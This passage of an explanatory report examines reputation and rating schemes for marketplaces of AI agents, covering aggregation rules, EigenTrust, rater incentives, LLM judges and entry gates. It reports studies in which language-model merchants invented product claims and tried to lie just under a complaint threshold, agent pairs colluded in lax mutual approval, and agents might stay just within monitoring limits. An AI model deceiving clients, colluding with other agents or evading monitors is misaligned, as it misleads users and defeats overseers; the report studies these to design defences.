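| Median, no cap | 85 | 20 | 20 |

Xiong and colleagues compare the mean and the median by their breakdown points, the share of ratings an attacker must control to move the score to any value. That share is practically zero for an uncapped mean and about half for the median. In this example, the median is no harder to inflate than a capped mean, but it protects better against sabotage. A rival can drag a mean down to the target of 70 with just three false reports, because a zero is 70 points below that target, while a perfect rating is only 10 points above the inflation target of 90.

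The trimmed mean handles one absurd rating well but fails once there are more false ratings than it drops. For example, three ratings of 290 would raise the trimmed mean to 92.

The median and the trimmed mean also discard information that clients need. If an agent does perfect work on 19 batches and pays a fraudster on the twentieth, its median rating may still be perfect, and a trimmed mean may drop the report of that payment. The median is of little use when ratings record only success or failure, since an agent that succeeds 51 percent of the time has the same median as one that never fails. It is best suited to detailed ratings of ordinary quality, with a separate limit for serious harm.

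A marketplace can also cap each rater's influence. If one client leaves all 20 perfect ratings, the marketplace can average them into one before combining them with the rest, and the agent's score rises only to 81. A cap would have mattered on BNB Smart Chain, another blockchain Xiong and colleagues studied, where 76 raters left an average of 387 ratings each, or about seven for every agent they rated. A strict cap wastes evidence from a client with thousands of genuine jobs, so it may be better to let a rater's weight grow slowly with the number of jobs. Neither method works if a rater can easily return under other names.

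### Giving some raters more weight

A marketplace can give more weight to raters who have good reputations themselves, instead of paying raters to report honestly. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, eight good jobs reported by a rater with eight successes and no failures count as about 3.6. The same report from a rater with only two successes counts as 1.3.

Each rater's reputation depends on other raters, whose reputations depend on others. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, presents a way to calculate all these reputations together. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where some participants passed off fake files as real ones, but it works the same way for agents that hire one another.

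Suppose A, B and C subcontract invoices to each other. Each agent first takes the number of good jobs it got from each of the others and subtracts the number of bad ones. A has 6 for B and 2 for C, B has 5 for each of the others, and C has 3 for A and −4 for B. EigenTrust changes negative totals to zero, then divides each agent's totals by their sum:

| Rater | Share to A | Share to B | Share to C |
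|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| C | 1.00 | 0 | – |

Because every rater's shares add up to one, nobody gains influence by handing out enormous ratings.

All three agents start with a score of 1/3. To update an agent's score, EigenTrust multiplies each share it receives by the rater's current score and adds the results. A gets 1/3 × 0.50 from B and 1/3 × 1.00 from C, for a total of 0.50. B and C get 0.25 each. The next round uses these new scores, so A's ratings count for more. B rises to 0.375 while C stays at 0.25. After more rounds, the scores settle at 0.42 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.26 for C. B finishes ahead of C because more of its support comes from A.

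Now suppose B and C give all their weight to each other. A's score drops to zero after one round, so its ratings no longer count. B and C then swap scores of 0.58 and 0.42 in every round, so the calculation never settles.

EigenTrust prevents this by reserving part of the total score for agents that the designer already trusts:

new score = (1 − *a*) × (score from ratings) + *a* × (share reserved for trusted agents)

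If A is the only trusted agent and *a* is 0.2, the scores settle at 0.20 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.38 for C. The colluders still lead because A's good ratings continue to give them weight, which they pass back and forth. But if A finds their work bad and gives them no positive ratings, EigenTrust assigns A's weight to the trusted group, which here is only A. B and C then fall to zero, however highly they rate each other.

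Raising *a* to 0.5 would put A first even while it rates the others well. But half of all reputation would then come from the designer's choice of whom to trust. Kamvar and colleagues call the trusted participants essential and warn that none of them must belong to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. In a commercial market, competitors would have good reason to object to that choice.

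Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with 63 honest participants, three of them trusted. They added participants who always supplied fake files, up to 70 percent of the network. When these attackers did not know each other, fake files fell to around 10 percent of downloads. About 5 percent would have been bad even without attackers, because of honest mistakes. The test assumed that nobody tampered with the score calculation.

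EigenTrust scores are hard to use as a minimum for access. They add up to one across the network, so the average is 0.33 with three agents and 0.00033 with 3,000. They rank agents without showing whether even the best is any good. EigenTrust also sets a rater's negative total for an agent to zero, so a bad experience looks the same as no experience.

No method of ranking agents by who supports whom can avoid every such problem. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Reputation Systems*, considered three modest requirements:

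- The method must produce a ranking for any pattern of support.
- If one agent's supporters are stronger than another's, it must rank higher.
- If an agent ranks higher without having stronger supporters overall, at least one of its supporters must outrank one of the other agent's.

He proved that a method can meet any two of these but not all three. In his example, *a* supports *b*, *b* supports *c*, *c* supports *a*, and a fourth agent, *d*, also supports *a*. The natural order, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, breaks the third requirement because it puts *a* above *c* even though *a*'s two supporters, *c* and *d*, both rank below *b*, the only supporter of *c*. Every other order also breaks the second or third requirement.

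A designer has to decide whether many weak supporters can outweigh one strong one. Methods that add up support, such as EigenTrust, allow this, which benefits anyone who can create many weak supporters.

Weighting raters by reputation also assumes that agents who do good work give honest ratings. An agent could process invoices perfectly and still lie about its competitors. Kamvar and colleagues considered this danger, in the form of attackers who supplied only genuine files and used the reputation they earned to promote others who supplied fake ones.

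### Scoring rules in language-model systems

Recent systems for language-model agents use variations on these rules. In *DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents propose solutions to a task and mark one another's proposals. The system averages the marks, giving more weight to raters with better reputations, but the difference is small. A rater's weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reputation, which runs from 0 to 1, so the most reputable rater counts at most about 2.7 times as much as the least reputable.

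If the average mark passes a set level, the agent's reputation rises by a tenth of that mark multiplied by the gap between its current reputation and 1. With marks on a scale of 0 to 1, a mark of 0.9 raises a reputation of 0.50 to 0.545. Lou and colleagues intend lower marks for poor work to reduce reputation more, but the printed formula does the opposite. A mark of 0.4 would reduce a reputation of 0.50 to 0.48, while a mark of zero would leave it unchanged.

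Lou and colleagues tested DRF on Python programming problems and logic puzzles. All the agents used DeepSeek-R1 but were instructed to perform at low, medium or high ability. Choosing from 18 agents, DRF solved 92.9 percent of the programming problems, compared with 88.3 percent for DyLAN, an earlier system in which agents also evaluate each other. On the puzzles, DRF scored 70.5 percent and DyLAN 66.2 percent. Reputations separated the strong agents from the weak ones within 30 problems. However, Lou and colleagues told every rater to mark strictly, so the test doesn't show whether DRF can cope with raters who lie. The researchers also didn't run DRF without reputation to see how much of the gain came from it.

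*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, a system that treats agents as an ad hoc network, which has no central controller and lets members come and go. Each agent keeps its own scores for the others. A language model checks each message an agent receives and records whether it was useful or misleading. RAPS then applies the beta rule with a forgetting factor of 0.9, but it counts misbehaviour, so a higher score is worse. Every score starts at 0.5, and when an agent's score for another reaches 0.7, it stops sending that agent messages.

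With these settings, a good past can hide decline. If an agent judges others only on what it has seen for itself, a newcomer reaches the cut-off after two misleading messages in a row, while an agent with a long clean record reaches it after twelve.

RAPS also uses reports from other agents, and it scores how reliable each agent is as a witness separately from how well it does its work. A report counts against the witness if it differs too much from what the agent receiving it already believes, allowing for the uncertainty in both. This limits the damage from liars, but it may also delay honest warnings about an agent that has only just started behaving badly.

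Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and told some agents to lie. With three liars among five agents, RAPS answered 83.0 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 33.3 percent without the reputation scores. With one liar, the figures were 87.6 and 83.7 percent. With no liars, they were 88.2 and 86.9 percent, a difference of two questions.

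The benefit against many liars is far too large to be due to chance, but the task suited the method. The same unnamed commercial model answered 81.7 percent of the questions correctly on its own, so the model checking the messages could probably detect most of the lies. Checking an invoice without access to the delivery note would be harder.

DART updates reputation with a moving average, but subtracts two penalties from the latest performance figure. One is the agent's failure rate over its whole history, and the other is a measure of how abnormal its recent tasks have been. A single failure therefore lowers the score in three ways, because it reduces the performance figure and raises both penalties.

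Kumal and colleagues ran 19 agents through 150 tasks, such as querying databases and operating a simulated household, and repeated the experiment five times. When DART assigned work by skill alone, 89.1 percent of tasks succeeded. Adding reputation raised this to 90.4 percent. The full system, which also balances workloads, adjusts rewards and removes abnormal agents, reached 93.3 percent. Results varied by about two percentage points from run to run, so the 1.3-point gain from reputation alone could easily be chance.

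In a separate simulation, Kumal and colleagues added three attackers that corrupted 100, 70 and 60 percent of their work from round 30. DART removed them after 2, 11 and 20 rounds and removed no honest agents. But the attackers followed fixed scripts, and Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker that knew the rules might escape. DART removes an agent when its average abnormality over five tasks reaches 0.65, and no task can score above 1. An attacker that corrupted three of every five tasks, evenly spaced, and did the other two well would average about 0.6 at most and stay below the limit.

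## Why would the raters tell the truth?

A client who finds errors in a batch of invoices has to spend time reporting them, and the report mostly benefits other clients, some of whom may be competitors. Many people leave ratings anyway, so the more serious problem is that raters can have reasons to lie.

Jurca and Faltings's *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* gives some reasons why software agents might lie when they rate one another. An honest good report makes a rival look better, and it may bring new customers to an agent that the rater wants to keep hiring. A false bad report hurts the rival's reputation and may keep those customers away. For example, if agent A subcontracts some invoices to agent C, A might report C's good work as poor because the two compete for other jobs, and because C will have more time for A if fewer others hire it.

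Raters can also make side deals. B's operator could offer clients a $5 discount for five stars, or B and another agent could agree to praise each other. (An operator can also create fake raters in bulk, which calls for other defences.) Digital signatures do not solve the problem. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a signature shows which agent submitted a record but cannot guarantee that the record is true.

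### Retaliation on eBay

Buyers on eBay had good reason to fear retaliation before the 2008 rule change. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) analysed 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. About 70 percent of buyers and 70 percent of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49 percent of transactions, but both did so in 64 percent. Sellers rated 87 percent of the buyers who had already rated them and 51 percent of those who had not.

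A bad transaction may annoy both sides, so similar ratings alone prove little. But the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. When both sides left a problematic rating, the seller had rated second more than 85 percent of the time. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer had just complained, compared with three days if the buyer had been positive.

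Buyers seem to have understood the risk of retaliation. In most cases where only the buyer complained, the buyer had waited for the seller to rate first. Sellers could also use retaliation to bargain, because eBay would withdraw ratings if both sides agreed.

Bolton and colleagues considered two remedies. The platform could keep both ratings hidden until neither side can respond to the other, or it could let buyers leave extra ratings that sellers cannot answer. eBay chose the second. But some traders leave good ratings only to return the favour, and either remedy removes that motive. Fewer people might then report good transactions, and complaints would make up too much of the record.

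Agents that hire each other could retaliate in the same way and much faster. Hiding the ratings until both agents have submitted theirs would be an easy precaution.

### Why ratings drift upwards

Raters can be too generous even when nobody can retaliate. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market that already hid each side's rating until both had rated or the deadline had passed. The share of jobs rated five stars still rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years.

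More than half of the rise in star ratings was inflation rather than better work. Filippas and colleagues estimated this by training a model to predict star ratings from early written comments, then applying it to later ones. The comments had become warmer, but not nearly enough to explain the rise in stars. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

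The platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28 percent gave that worker at least four stars in public.

After ten months, the platform began to publish averages of the private ratings, grouped so that workers could rarely tell which employer had given which rating. The private ratings started rising immediately, though the written comments barely changed. The ratings probably rose because employers did not want to damage a worker's prospects. Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain the rise, since individual ratings stayed hidden. As bad ratings become rarer, each one does more damage, and raters become even more reluctant to give one.

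Ratings of AI agents might inflate more slowly than ratings of freelancers, because clients may feel less sympathy for software. But a client who knows the person behind C could be just as reluctant to leave a bad rating. Such leniency produces scores that hardly distinguish anyone. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, in *Engineering cooperation*, cite an analysis of eBay in which the average trader had 99.3 percent positive feedback and the median trader had 100 percent.

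### Paying raters for good predictions

A marketplace could pay raters to be honest, but often it can check their reports only against each other. Paying raters to agree fails when most work is good, because a client who gets a bad result may still expect the next client to report a good one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a success rate of 85 percent or 45 percent. After one bad result, the client should expect the next client to report a good one with a probability of 54 percent, so a client paid for agreement does better to lie.

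*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives raters a reason to tell the truth through a method called peer prediction. Each rater only has to report what happened. The marketplace uses that report to forecast what another rater will report, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast is.

Suppose C is equally likely to succeed on 90 percent of batches or on 30 percent. After one good result, the chance that C is the better type rises from 50 to 75 percent, so the chance that the next client also gets a good result is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.75. After one bad result, the same calculation gives 0.375. The marketplace then pays, in dollars,

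payment = 1 − (forecast − next report)²

where the next report counts as 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad.

| Client reports | Payment if next report is good | Payment if next report is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $0.94 | $0.44 |
| Bad | $0.61 | $0.86 |

If the next client is honest, a client earns 14 cents more on average by telling the truth than by lying. After a good result, the average is $0.81 for honesty and $0.67 for lying. After a bad result, it is $0.77 for honesty and $0.63 for lying.

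The payments can also reward effort. A client who never checks the work can earn $0.74 on average by always reporting "good", while one who checks and reports honestly earns $0.79. A check that costs more than six cents is therefore not worth making. Miller and colleagues show that the marketplace can scale up the payments to cover the cost, but a $5 check would require payments about 90 times as large. The marketplace could lower the average payment by subtracting a fixed amount from each one, though some raters would then owe it money.

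A large enough scale can also outweigh a side deal. For honesty about C to be worth more than a $5 discount, the scale would have to be about $36. It would have to be far larger for an established agent like A, which has succeeded on 90 batches out of 100, because one more report hardly changes the forecast. Under the beta rule, the forecast is 92/103 after a good report and 91/103 after a bad one. The benefit of honesty is the scale times the square of that difference, so outweighing a $5 discount would take a scale of more than $53,000. Such reports still matter because A's quality can change, and clients rely on them to find out when it gets worse.

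### If every rater says "good"

A more basic flaw in the method is that if every client reports "good" regardless of the result, each earns $0.94, which is more than anyone can expect from honesty. A client who reports a bad result while the others report "good" would get only $0.61, so nobody gains by doing so. Even if everyone always reported "bad", they would earn $0.86 each.

Miller and colleagues suggest making raters fund one another's payments, so that their gains and losses always sum to zero and they cannot all profit from lying. But raters who always say "good" would still save the effort of checking. The marketplace could also wait until all the reports are in before choosing at random which ones to compare. That would make it harder for two raters to coordinate, but it would not help if every rater said "good".

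*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed rewarding answers that are more common than raters collectively predicted. Each client would report a result and estimate how many others will report a bad one. If clients predicted that 10 percent would report a bad result and 20 percent do, those who reported it earn a high score. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, "good" is no more common than expected and earns no bonus. However, clients have to answer an extra question, and each still has to expect the others to be honest.

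Jurca and Faltings use a simpler scheme, which pays for a report only if it matches the next one about the same agent. They show that raters still earn more by telling the truth as long as fewer than half of all reports are false. But their proof assumes that agents do not collude. It also assumes that an agent that fails once is more likely than not to fail the next time, which is not true of an agent with A's record.

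A marketplace that can audit some of the work has a better option. It could, for example, audit a random 2 percent of batches and compare the results with the clients' reports. To deter a client tempted to lie by a $5 discount, the fine for a lie exposed by an audit would have to exceed $250. Telling the truth would then be the client's best choice whatever other clients did. The drawbacks are the cost of the audits and the risk that clients will stop leaving ratings if an honest mistake could cost them $250. The marketplace could reduce the fine by auditing more often, or use disagreements between raters to choose which batches to audit.

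### Agents that treat clients differently

Peer prediction also assumes that one client's experience helps predict another's. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) contrasts a web service that runs the same program for everybody with a barber who can rush any customer he likes. B's operator could behave like the barber and skip the delivery notes only for small clients, who rarely check. A small client's complaint would then be a poor guide to what a large client will report.

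Jurca and Faltings propose a system of refunds and fines instead. The provider can first admit failure and refund the client, in which case no rating counts against it. If the provider claims success and the client complains, one of them must be lying. The mechanism cannot identify the liar, so it lowers the provider's reputation and charges the client a small fine.

The main threat to the provider is that a cheated client will leave. In their example, a pizza costs $1, a courier costs the provider 80 cents per delivery, and 99 percent of deliveries are on time. By their formula, the provider will send the courier promptly and refund late orders if a dollar from the customer's next order is worth more than 84 cents today. It may not be worth that much if the customer rarely orders.

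Even then, service may not always be honest. A customer may put up with some late pizzas if the other restaurant charges 20 percent more, especially if complaining brings a fine. A customer who complains every time despite the fine can eventually persuade the provider to behave, and an operator could program an agent to do this. But the scheme requires the provider to know when it has failed, and an invoice agent may not detect that it has misread a delivery note.

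### Penalising liars without knowing the truth

A platform can also accept that its reports are unreliable and allow for the errors. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* tested this approach on language models that wrote product listings. The simulated platform could not tell whether a claim was true. It received only complaints, which came from some of the misled buyers and, by mistake, from about 5 percent of satisfied ones.

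If more than 7.5 percent of a merchant's buyers complained, the merchant's reputation fell by

*c* × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

where *c* sets the overall severity and reputation runs from 0 to 1. Below 7.5 percent there was no penalty, which protected honest merchants from mistaken complaints. The reputation term is there because the researchers assumed that buyers check trusted merchants less carefully, so that each lie leads to fewer complaints. For the same complaint rate, a merchant with a perfect reputation therefore lost 4.6 times as much as one with none.

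The experiment used Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96 percent under the beta rule and 91 percent under a penalty proportional to all complaints. The rule also did best on a combined measure of harm to buyers and to honest merchants, whichever model wrote the listings.

But the penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants lied. They lied much less only when the researchers added a short note to a merchant's instructions after its rating fell, prompting it to reconsider what might have reduced its reputation and sales. A neutral note at the same points had almost no effect. When the lesson stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of its added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A platform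 can impose the penalty, but it may need the merchants' operators to add the note.

The simulated buyers made mistakes but had no motive to lie, so the results are less reassuring for a market with competing merchants. An honest merchant with 100 sales and five mistaken complaints would exceed the limit if a competitor arranged three more. The rule also stops working if misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

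A merchant could also lie just enough to stay below the limit. When the researchers told the models to try this, the models overshot, and 47 to 77 percent of their added claims were false. These models are old by late 2026 standards, so newer ones may be better at it.

### Agents that go easy on each other

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on leniency between agents. Two agents each looked for bugs in a piece of code, then decided whether to accept the other's conclusion. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after seeing the complete log of the other's work, but messages were too short to hold the log, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. However, agents earned ten points for each verdict that matched whether the work was right, so accepting usually scored higher than rejecting.

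Cahyono counted a round as collusion if both agents accepted anyway. After a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions. There were 15 such histories for each of three models. The table shows the percentage of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
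| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and agents know it | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Ten-point fine, no explanation | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Ten-point fine, with explanation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and both memories erased | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that never received the reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion and the agents' memories kept it going. The fine had only a weak effect, which seems to be because it just cancelled the ten points for accepting correct work, and a larger fine might have done more.

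Replacing one agent helped only if the reward had stopped. In that case, the newcomer rejected everything, although the remaining agent still accepted between 56 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the model. If the reward continued, newcomers learned to accept too. Even when the newcomer ran on a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

"Collusion" is a strong word for much of this. The agents faced a rule they could not satisfy, and accepting a reasonable summary was a sensible response. Most pairs began doing so without explicitly agreeing to. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faulty work, they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence that lax checking can become a habit than that agents will conspire to pass bad work.

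A marketplace that uses agents as raters should still take the habit seriously. It could assign a new rater to each job and hide past dealings with the agent from that rater. Erasing only part of the memory would be risky, since collusion continued in eight of the nine cases where Cahyono tried it. The surest remedy was to make the rule possible to follow, so a marketplace that wants raters to check delivery notes must give them the notes.

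### Language models as judges

An automated judge can rate every batch, while a client might check only a small sample. It also has no need to fear retaliation and no business of its own to protect. But it can judge only what it sees. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* tested language models with two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features. When one feature was false, Gemma chose the padded listing 80 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini chose it at least 95 percent of the time, however many features were false, and Llama almost always chose it.

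The models could not check the claims, so a careful human might have chosen the same listings. The result is a warning about any judge, human or AI, that lacks evidence. If a judge of invoice work sees only the agent's own summary, the agent can raise its rating by writing a more impressive one.

Using two judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the same study, GPT-4.1 mini sorted the merchants' explanations of their behaviour into categories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with it on 93 percent of a sample of 400. This agreement shows the categories are fairly clear, but both models could have misread the same explanations.

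Shared mistakes matter most when the judge runs on the same model as the agent it rates. Suppose an agent gets 10 percent of invoices wrong, and its judge misses 70 percent of the errors because it misreads the same documents. The agent's reported accuracy would be 97 percent. Suppose a rival on another model gets only 6 percent wrong, but the judge misses just 20 percent of its errors. The rival's reported accuracy would be about 95 percent, so the worse agent would rank first. All the raters in Lou and colleagues' tests of DRF shared a model with the agents they rated, so they might all have missed the same errors.

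Cahyono cites earlier work in which models from the same family more often made the same choice without communicating. Peer prediction would reward them for agreeing. With the payments in the example above, two copies of a model that both approve a wrong invoice would earn $0.94 each, while an accountant who caught the error would get $0.61 if the marketplace compared the accountant's report with a copy's. Choosing the comparison report at random would not help if most of the judges were copies.

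Miller and colleagues describe a related problem with human reviewers. A reviewer who can predict the next reviewer's opinion from something other than the quality of the work has a reason to report that prediction instead of their own opinion. For example, a judge might see that an invoice is wrong but also that its neat layout will convince the other judges. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for a separate rating of each aspect that helps to predict the next report, which here would mean one for accuracy and one for presentation.

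A judge from another model family might catch more of an agent's errors. To find out, the marketplace would have to compare the judge's verdicts with audited batches, separately for each model the agents run on, and repeat the comparison whenever an operator changed models.

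## How do scores decide who gets work and who gets in?

A marketplace can give each job to the highest scorer, or share jobs out so that higher-scoring agents get more of them. It can also set a gate, which is a minimum score for entry, or tiers that open up more valuable work and wider permissions. Or it can admit everyone and limit how much money a client puts at risk with each agent. Operators have very different reasons to improve under these rules, even when the scores are the same.

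### Picking the best agent or sharing the work

Suppose agent A scores 92, B scores 90 and C scores 60, and the invoice market has 1,000 jobs a month that each bring a profit of $1. If the highest-scoring agent gets every job, raising B's score by three points would earn its operator $1,000 a month. Raising C's score by 20 points would earn its operator nothing, and A's operator has no reason to improve A while B stays behind.

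If the marketplace shares the jobs in proportion to scores, A gets 380, B gets 372 and C gets 248. An extra point is now worth about $3 a month to each agent. All three have a weak incentive to improve, and the worst agent still gets about a quarter of the work.

Other rules fall in between. Qi and colleagues calculate a matching score by adding an agent's reputation and skill and subtracting its current workload. An agent's chance of getting the job is proportional to *e* raised to the power of that score. If two agents differ only in reputation, one with 0.9 gets the job over one with 0.6 about 57 percent of the time. Multiplying reputation by ten in the formula raises this to 95 percent, so the designer can choose how close the rule is to winner-takes-all.

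However, their printed algorithm gives each job to the agent with the highest chance, so only the workload term spreads the work. They tested it with 20 GPT-4 agents over 50 rounds, and the success rate rose from 80 to 94 percent. A simulator decided whether each task succeeded, and the researchers tried no other routing rule, so how much reputation contributed is unknown.

Many marketplaces also consider price. AI-Work, the simulated gig market, ranks bids by

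reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4

and adds some random variation. Under this formula, an agent with a reputation of 0.6 has to charge 46 percent less than one with 0.9 to rank level with it. When Chiu and colleagues had language models compete, GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15 percent, with winning bids that averaged 55 percent of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly better reputation but charged 73 percent, and it won only 11 percent.

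### Effort near a gate

Suppose market access is worth $100 to the operator of any agent that scores at least 90, and each extra point costs the operator $5. If the agent scores 88, its operator can get it in for $10, so the operator pays. If it scores 60, the operator would have to spend $150 to gain $100, so the operator gives up. If it scores 97, the last seven points bring no extra benefit, so if each point also costs $5 to maintain, the operator can save $35 by letting quality slip until the score falls to 90.

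If the market instead paid $1 for every point, a perfect agent would still get $100, but nobody would improve, because each point costs $5 to gain. To motivate improvement, the market would have to pay more than $5 a point, or over $450 to an agent at 90. The gate motivates agents within 20 points of it for much less money, but it does nothing for the rest. If the first improvements are cheap and later ones expensive, as they often are, a proportional rule looks better, because even a small reward can get weak agents to fix their simplest faults.

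Tiers change which agents try to raise their scores. If the market replaces the single gate with four, at 60, 70, 80 and 90, and each is worth $25, only agents within five points of the next tier will climb. An agent at 57 now has a reason to climb, when before it would have given up. But an agent at 72 would have climbed 18 points to reach the single gate, and now it has no reason to leave its tier. Tiers can also increase the temptation to cheat if each one gives the agent control of more money.

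Operators who cannot predict their scores exactly will keep a margin above the gate, so a little uncertainty can reduce the slipping. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, predicts that advanced agents will learn to stay just within fixed monitoring limits, for example by slowing their transactions to avoid triggering an alarm. It recommends limits that change and are hidden from agents. Hidden entry requirements would have the drawbacks of any secret scoring rule, so this advice suits monitoring better than admission.

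A designer should also look at agents' actual scores before setting a minimum. In Qi and colleagues' simulation, final reputations ranged from 0.43 to 0.56. A minimum of 0.8 would have excluded every agent, although together they completed 94 percent of the tasks in the last round. If most clients set similar minimums, an operator who would rather not be scored has little choice but to accept scoring.

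### Wrongful admission and exclusion

Luck can get a weak agent admitted or a good one rejected, especially when the record is short. The table shows how often an agent that succeeds on 95 percent of jobs and one that succeeds on 70 percent would each pass different tests.

| Test | Good agents admitted (95%) | Weak agents admitted (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 successes in 10 jobs | 60% | 3% |
| At least 9 in 10 | 91% | 15% |
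| 10 in 10, with one retry | 84% | 6% |
| At least 18 in 20 | 92% | 4% |

The strictest test keeps out nearly all the weak agents but also 40 percent of the good ones. If good and weak applicants are equally common, it is better than a test that accepts nine out of ten good agents only when admitting a weak agent does more than 2.6 times as much harm as turning away a good one. That might be true for construction contracts but not for stationery invoices.

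Longer tests reduce both mistakes but require more trial jobs. A single retry is a compromise that requires fewer, because only the agents that fail the first time need more testing. Unlimited retries would defeat the purpose of the test, because a weak agent has a better than even chance of passing the strict test at least once in 25 attempts. Its operator could make all 25 attempts at the same time by entering copies of the agent. A fee for each attempt would discourage this, and would also make it more expensive to abandon a bad record and return under a new name.

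If the marketplace keeps checking agents after admission, it has more chances to remove a good one because of bad luck. Suppose it removes any agent that fails twice within ten jobs. A good agent would last only 74 jobs on average, and a weak one about seven. To keep more good agents, the marketplace could base removal on a longer record, or set a lower standard for staying than for getting in.

Admitting a weak agent is also easier to notice than rejecting a good one, because clients complain about the weak agent, while the rejected one does no work and leaves no evidence. With equal numbers of good and weak applicants, 29 percent of those that fail the strict test would be good, and the marketplace's ratings would not show this. A manager who sees only complaints will tend to keep making the test stricter. To find out how many good agents the test keeps out, the marketplace would have to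 admit some rejected agents at random and see how they do.

### New agents and early winners

A new agent has no record, so it gets no work that would let it build one. This is called the cold start problem, and always picking the highest scorer makes it worse.

For example, suppose agents X and Y are both new. X succeeds 70 percent of the time and Y 95 percent. Under the beta rule, both start at 0.50. X happens to get the first job, and the marketplace switches to Y only if X's score falls below 0.50, which happens only if X's failures outnumber its successes at some point. There is a 57 percent chance that they never do, in which case no client ever tries Y, the better agent.

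Human freelancers can take only so much work, which leaves some for others, but an AI agent can run many copies of itself at once. Chiu and colleagues simulated a market of 100 agents that acted at random, so that any concentration of work came from the market's rules and not from the agents' strategies. As the number of jobs an agent could take in each round rose, the agents with the best reputations captured a disproportionate share.

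Work was less concentrated when there were more types of job. Chiu and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every agent gets the same amount of work and close to 1 if one agent gets it all. The coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own reputation score, because different agents led in different niches. Real operators might respond by training one agent for many niches, which the random agents could not plan to do.

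If A really is the best agent, a good score should send it most of the work. Concentration is risky because A's lead may have come from luck, or A may get worse when clients no longer have a tested alternative.

### Who pays for a first chance?

The simplest remedy is a generous starting score. AI-Work starts each newcomer at the average reputation for its type of job. In the simulations of concentration, this starting score counted as much as just one job. If the average was 0.6, one perfect job would raise a newcomer's score to 0.8 and one complete failure would lower it to 0.3. The starting score makes below-average newcomers look better than they are, which hurts the clients who hire them.

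Tests shift the burden of establishing an agent's reputation to its operator. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) lists benchmarks and certificates among the ways an agent can build a reputation without doing jobs. In AI-Work, agents that sit out a round to train, or that bid and win nothing, take a test that updates their public reputation. This gives losing bidders a way to build a record, but operators may tune their agents to the test.

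Trial tasks, such as the smaller security jobs in Chishti and Oyinloye's design, give more realistic evidence, but if the jobs are real, clients suffer from the mistakes. The invoice market could use old invoices whose correct outcomes it already knows, so no money is at risk. Someone would still have to pay for the agent's computing time, and an operator might recognise the old invoices and take more care than usual.

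A marketplace can also reserve some ordinary work for agents it knows little about. If newcomers succeed on 70 percent of jobs and veterans on 95 percent, giving newcomers 5 percent of the work adds about 12 failures per 1,000 jobs. Later clients benefit from what the marketplace learns, but the clients who get the newcomers suffer the failures. A discount for those clients would spread the burden more fairly.

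Instead of fixing a percentage, the marketplace can give little-tried agents a bonus that shrinks as evidence accumulates. Computer scientists call this an upper confidence bound. In the standard version, the ranking is

average result + √(2 × ln(total jobs) / agent's jobs)

After 100 jobs, an agent that has averaged 0.90 over 90 jobs ranks at 1.22, and one that has averaged 0.80 over ten ranks at 1.76, so the less-tried agent gets the next job. Lou and colleagues use a version of this in DRF, where the ranking also accounts for each agent's price, and they combine it with a minimum reputation. The bonus can't help an agent that a gate excludes altogether, because that agent gets no jobs and so can't raise its score.

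An established agent, A, could sponsor a newcomer, C, and lose some of its own reputation or money if C fails. This gives A a reason to be careful, and A knows more about C than the marketplace does. But sponsors may charge for the favour or prefer agents from their own company, and they have little reason to help a future competitor.

A newcomer can vouch for itself by putting down a deposit, which favours operators with money to spare. Gatta and colleagues suggest that a very large deposit might make cheating relatively more attractive, if tying up the money costs more than an honest operator can earn.

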